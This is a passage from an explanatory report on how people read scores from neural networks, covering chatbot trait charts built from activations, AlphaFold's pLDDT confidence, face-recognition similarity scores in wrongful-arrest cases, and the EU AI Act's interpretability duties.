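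$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t)^2}$$

Both run from −1 to 1, so a participant who was off by 0.5 on every trait would have an error of 0.5.

In the second conversation, people with either chart had smaller errors than people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. People with the changing chart had smaller errors than people with the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations. Both comparisons use the average score over the conversation. The changing chart had no significant advantage when the researchers used the score at the start or end instead.

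The charts showed the same kind of score that the researchers used to grade participants' ratings. Karny and colleagues argue that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single moment. That is true, but participants who saw the changing chart could estimate the average from its history without learning anything about how the chatbot behaves. The result is therefore good evidence that people can read the chart, but weaker evidence that they understood the chatbot better.

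The scores passed a stricter version of the earlier check, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people also rated 60 of its prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by about one point on a ten-point scale. Like the earlier check, though, this one compared the scores with the instructions, not with the replies.

One result from the first conversation suggests that the scores may not match the replies well. Before talking to the chatbot, people had seen only its system prompt. After they talked to it, their average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for an ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing character. Karny and colleagues conclude that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. Another explanation is that the scores reflect the system prompt better than they reflect the replies, so people who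 judge by the replies move further from the scores.

The researchers describe four participants in detail, three of them with a clear result for empathy:

| Topics of the conversation | Chart | Average empathy score | Participant's empathy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance (later part of the conversation) | Fixed | −0.51 | −0.7 |
| Politics and retirement savings | Changing | −0.46 | −0.4 |
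| Making friends, work as an audiobook narrator | Changing | −0.38 | +1.0 |

The participant who talked about finance found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", which matched the score. The one who asked about making friends ignored the chart and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". Karny and colleagues treat this rating as a large error, though they note that the replies read as supportive on the surface. They argue that a model's activations can contain a tendency that its text doesn't show. That is possible, but requests for practical advice could also have affected the score. A supportive reply may matter more than a negative score to a user who wants to know how a chatbot will treat them.

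The study also measured how well people thought they could predict the chatbot. Their confidence rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale in the group without a chart and didn't rise in the others. The researchers suggest that the charts reduced overconfidence. A significant change in one group and none in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, but the idea is worth testing directly.

### Whether readers know what the number means

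Few displays of this kind exist for the public. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven interfaces that let people inspect or change a model's internals. Only three, TalkTuner and the two trait charts, are for people without technical training, and people who worked on each of them also co-wrote the survey. The list is meant as a set of examples, so it may not be complete.

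Newer tools can show several internal numbers at once. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents an interface that classifies text as written by a person or an AI. It highlights words and shows a card for each influential autoencoder feature, with a label, a score for how well the label fits, and the feature's contribution to the logit.

How much a logit contribution changes the detector's probability depends on the starting point. If the detector converts its logit to a probability with the usual sigmoid function, a contribution of 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. A reader might wrongly assume that the same number on a feature's card always changes the probability by the same amount. Readers could also mistake the label's score for the detector's confidence.

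Huang and colleagues warn that displays that describe what a model "believes" or "wants" encourage people to see intentions in statistical patterns. They recommend describing internals in computational terms, but leave open whether this would change how people think about the model.

Researchers have rarely tested whether people can say what a displayed number means, but Kaur and colleagues examined how data scientists described their charts and found that few described them correctly. The trait-chart experiments instead measured trust, usefulness, and how closely ratings matched the scores.

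Researchers could adapt the question that Gigerenzer and colleagues asked about rain forecasts by showing people a chart labeled "50% empathetic" and asking what it means. People might answer that half of the replies are empathetic, that the next reply has a 50% chance of being empathetic, or that the score is half of the highest one the researchers got from their own test prompts. Only the last answer is right, and someone could copy the 50% correctly onto a rating form without knowing that.

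## Confidence scores in deployed systems

Biologists and police officers already work with scores from inside a neural network. AlphaFold scores each part of a predicted protein structure, and face recognition software scores how similar two faces are. There is less evidence about how people use scores from language models, because few users see token probabilities.

### AlphaFold's score for each part of a protein

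AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. A public database holds more than 200 million of its predictions, according to *Fold or flop*. AlphaFold2 gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test).

*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains the underlying test, LDDT, which compares a prediction with a structure from an experiment. It takes the $n$ pairs of atoms that lie within a certain radius of each other in the experimental structure. It then counts the pairs $n_\delta$ whose distance in the prediction is right to within $\delta$ ångströms (one ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), typically for four values of $\delta$:

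$$\text{LDDT} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\delta \in \{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \frac{n_\delta}{n}$$

Suppose an amino acid has 20 such pairs, and the prediction gets 10 of them right to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The shares are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so the LDDT is 0.775, or 77.5 on the scale of 0 to 100.

Most proteins in the database have no experimental structure to compare with, so AlphaFold2 must estimate the result of this test. During training, a separate part of the network learns to predict the LDDT from 384 internal values for each amino acid, much as a probe makes predictions from an activation. It then makes the same estimate for new proteins. The score also has a clearer meaning than a token probability, because DeepMind trained it to predict a specific kind of accuracy.

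Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested how well high confidence scores correspond to accurate positions. They laid each prediction over a structure determined by X-ray crystallography and measured the distance between the two positions of each amino acid's central carbon atom.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share with an error over 2 Å |
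|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score clearly separates accurate parts from inaccurate ones. Even when researchers crystallised the same molecule in two different ways, the median difference was 0.3 Å, and 5% of the atoms differed by more than 2 Å. Errors in the top confidence band were about twice as common as expected from this comparison.

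The top band also contained 86% of the amino acids in the study. Given the error rates in the table, this means that about two-thirds of all errors over 2 Å were in parts with a score above 90. A biologist who checked only the low-scoring parts would have missed most of the errors. The two-thirds figure would be different for human proteins, where only 36% of amino acids score above 90.

Some of these errors don't count against pLDDT, because it estimates only local distances. Many proteins consist of several domains, compact units that fold separately. If AlphaFold2 predicts two domains correctly but places them at the wrong angle, nearly all the local distances are right even though many atoms are in the wrong place. When Terwilliger and colleagues corrected for such large-scale distortions, the median deviation of a whole structure fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å.

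But the predictions also had local errors. In one protein, six neighbouring amino acids with scores above 90 matched the X-ray data poorly. Among amino acids with scores of 70 or more, 20% of the side chains (the parts that branch off the protein's backbone) had a different shape in the experimental structure, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the data.

Terwilliger and colleagues also cite DeepMind's own check, in which the score was equally likely to be too high or too low and had a correlation of 0.76 with the true LDDT, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in accuracy. The score is a good guide to which regions to trust, but a single high score doesn't guarantee that a particular side chain is in the right place, which could matter to someone designing a drug to bind there.

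### How biologists are told to read it

The database colours scores above 90 dark blue, those from 70 to 90 cyan, those from 50 to 70 yellow and lower ones orange. *pLDDT*, a page in the AlphaFold course from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), warns that high scores for every domain don't mean the domains are positioned correctly relative to each other. A separate measure, the predicted aligned error, covers relative positions, and EMBL-EBI's *PAE* explains how to read it from a square plot beside the structure.

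A score below 50 can mean either that the region is naturally flexible and has no fixed structure, or that it has one AlphaFold2 lacks the information to predict. These correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but both are shown in the same orange.

AlphaFold2 can also give high confidence scores to a structure that a protein has only some of the time. It predicts a helix in the protein 4E-BP2 with high confidence, but the helix forms only when 4E-BP2 binds to a partner. EMBL-EBI notes that the bound structure was in AlphaFold2's training data.

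Researchers don't always describe pLDDT carefully. Goulet and Cambillau (2022), in *Present Impact of AlphaFold2 Revolution on Structural Biology*, write it with a percent sign and say that values above 90% mean side-chain positions are as accurate as those in crystal structures. Side chains with scores above 90 are usually accurate, but the percent sign makes the score look like a probability of being right. *Advances and opportunities for computational interrogation of plant proteins* warns against treating pLDDT as a measure of resolution, the smallest detail an experiment can distinguish.

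Software can add to the confusion. UCSF ChimeraX's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring* describes the viewing program's colour scale, which differs from the database's and changes gradually instead of in bands. Files with AlphaFold structures also store pLDDT in the field that experimental structures use for the "temperature factor". Proteopedia's *AlphaFold pLDDT and expected distance error* notes that a high pLDDT, unlike a high temperature factor, means high confidence. A program that treated the two numbers alike could colour the most reliable parts as the least certain.

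### Similarity scores for faces

Face recognition software usually compares a photograph with a database of known people. According to AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, Amazon's service finds the face in each image, turns it upright and converts it into a vector of numbers. It then compares two vectors and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer chooses a threshold, and their system can treat any pair that scores above it as a match.

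This score depends only on the two photographs being compared, so it can't be the probability that they show the same person. That probability also depends on who else is in the database and on what investigators already know. Suppose a database contains photographs of identical twins, and both score 99 against an image of one of them. Only one twin can be the person in the image, so the two probabilities can't both be 99%.

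Amazon's explanation of its face-matching score mixes two meanings, probability and similarity. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* calls the score a measure of "how likely two faces in an image are the same person", then explains a score of 95% as "95% similarity". It adds that even a score of 99% doesn't guarantee a match.

A test that AWS cites can show why the size of the database matters. The laboratory iBeta used high-quality identity photographs and a threshold of 95. In the demographic group with the worst result, Rekognition correctly rejected 99.99988% of the pairs that showed different people. That leaves a false match rate $f$ of 1.2 per million comparisons. For a search of a database with $N$ photographs of other people, the expected number of false matches is

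$$\text{false matches} = N \times f$$

The table assumes that the database also contains one photograph of the right person and that the software finds it. The last column gives the share of matches that are correct over many such searches.

| Photographs in the database | Expected false matches per search | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 45% |
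| 40 million | 48 | 2% |

Every match in the table has a score above 95. A police officer who took the score as a probability would be roughly right with the smallest database and badly wrong with the largest. Ranking the matches helps, since the right photograph will often come first. But if the person isn't in the database, every match is false, including the top-ranked one.

A database of 40 million is realistic. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that a system used by police in Florida contains about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photographs. The system uses another company's software, so Rekognition's error rate doesn't apply to it directly. Police also often search with surveillance images, which are much worse than the photographs in iBeta's test.

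### The Rekognition test and Amazon's reply

*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, searched a database of 25,000 arrest photographs for every member of Congress. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software at its default confidence threshold of 80%. The software falsely matched 28 members with other people. Nearly 40% of these false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

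About 5% of the searches for the 535 members produced false matches. Each search involved 25,000 comparisons, so there were about 13.4 million comparisons in total and only one false match per 480,000. Both rates are correct, so a critic could quote the first and someone selling the software could quote the second.

Suppe (2018) reported in the USA Today article *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* that the test counted matches at "80 percent certainty or more". All 28 false matches passed this threshold. Reading the scores as certainty would have been right if they had been calibrated probabilities.

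Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), the company said it advised police to use at least 95%, and one of its managers recommended 99%. Amazon repeated the test at 99% with a database 30 times as large and reported no misidentifications. This supports the claim that the threshold matters, but Amazon ran the test itself. A higher threshold also makes the software miss more true matches, which a count of misidentifications doesn't show.

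Police didn't necessarily follow this advice. *About-Face*, by the Project On Government Oversight, notes that Amazon had earlier published an example with a police client that used an 85% threshold. It also describes how Amazon helped a sheriff's office in Oregon set up a system that returned the five most similar faces, however low their scores. The office told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. Amazon at first defended this practice on the grounds that people reviewed every lead, then returned to recommending 99%. AWS now has a moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face matching in criminal investigations.

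A threshold chosen for one company's software also doesn't carry over to another's. In BuzzFeed News' *We Tested the FBI's Most Wanted List*, the expert Kroll says that such scores are specific to each model and that Amazon hadn't explained what its score meant. A customer can give the score a clearer meaning by measuring error rates on its own photographs, as AWS recommends. This is similar to recalibration, except that it has to account for the database as well as the score.

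### Police who treat a match as an identification

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 police departments that documented their use of face recognition in detail. Fifteen had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting those people to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own rules. One police report called an unconfirmed match a "100% match". The departments aren't a random sample, so the figures don't show how common such arrests are nationally.

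Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child, and the sheriff's office in Jacksonville searched for his face in the Florida database. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports that the investigating officer noted that a sergeant there had told him the images showed a "93% match" to Robert Dillon. Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away, was arrested, but prosecutors didn't pursue the case. He is now suing, arguing that the wording was misleading because the score measures similarity, not the likelihood that someone committed a crime.

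The officer's notes suggest that he got the number from a colleague, so he might not have seen even a careful explanation on the software's screen. The sheriff's office that operates the database says its results are never "matches" and require independent investigation.

A correct match can also lead police to arrest the wrong person. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a man whom police arrested for messages someone else had sent to an officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The sender had used photographs of the man found online. The software found the right face, so even a perfectly calibrated probability that two photographs show the same person would have been close to 100%. That probability does not measure whether the man in the photographs sent the messages, which is what the police needed to know.

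In Kentucky, a detective used software to match a man on a bank's security video with a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the software also linked the video to a Facebook profile under a different name, and that the detective concluded, for reasons he didn't record, that the profile was Osorio's. Osorio spent about two weeks in custody before his release on bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

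In November 2026, a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to continue, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The ruling came before any trial, so a court still has to establish what the detective did.

### Why case records can't isolate the effect of a score

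These records can show that police broke their own rules, left out evidence or described a similarity score as something else. According to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, police didn't tell the judge who issued the warrant that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant where the crime took place, or that a search of licence plate records had found no sign of Dillon's car nearby.

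It is much harder to show that the displayed number caused an arrest. Jalil Richardson spent nearly three months in jail after software in Jacksonville gave an "85 percent match" between him and a man selling a stolen car. The buyer and the buyer's brother then picked Richardson out of a photo line-up. Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026) quotes a statement from the sheriff's office saying it is wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor. Two witnesses picked Dillon from photographs too.

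The line-ups weren't independent of the software, though. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes the ACLU's argument that a false match will resemble the real offender because the software is designed to find lookalikes. Police choose the other people in a line-up because they look like the suspect rather than the offender, so an innocent suspect may still look the most like the offender. A witness who picks him may only be confirming the similarity that the software found.

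This argument supports the claim that the search led to the arrest, but the confidence score might have made no difference. If the software had shown Richardson's photograph without "85 percent", the police could still have put him in the same line-up, and the witnesses could have made the same choice. To separate the effect of the score from that of the search, researchers would have to show the same candidates to two groups of investigators and give only one group the scores.

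The cases that become public are also a selected group. Reason reports that the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had arrested since 2019 because of false matches. The list doesn't show how often an officer saw a low score and rightly dropped a lead, or how often a false match led to an arrest that never became public.

Police statistics can help with the missing comparison, but the meaning of an error rate depends on its denominator. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites a trial in Western Australia in which cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The police reported an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the number of wrong alerts divided by all scans. Almost 4% of the alerts were wrong, and that figure is more useful to an officer who has just received one.

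### Token probabilities and the law

Access to a language model's token probabilities depends on the company that runs it. In the 2025 medical tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, for example, the probabilities were available for GPT-4o but not for Claude or Gemini. Companies can change this with a new model or a new version of the service. Anyone who runs an open model with software such as vLLM can read the probabilities directly.

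These probabilities are mainly available to developers. Consumer chatbots normally show only the answer, and the coloured words and dashboards in the experiments with users were research prototypes. Anthropic's pre-release audits use readouts of activations, but these are for researchers. Token probabilities therefore have no public record comparable to the one for face recognition.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring that people can interpret confidence scores. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. For remote facial identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

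Under the amended Act, these duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They concern how the output is used, so they don't require a developer to reveal logits, token probabilities or activations. A similarity score with clear instructions and measured error rates might be enough to meet them. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, and the Act's transparency rule for chatbots requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI.

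Other rules limit what police may do after a match, whatever number the software displays. Eurasia Review notes that in Western Australia, a live alert alone isn't grounds for arrest, and that a 2024 settlement in Detroit requires independent evidence before police can seek a warrant. Such a rule can protect people even if an officer misunderstands the score. But the arrests in Florida and Kentucky show that police may have a similar rule and not follow it.
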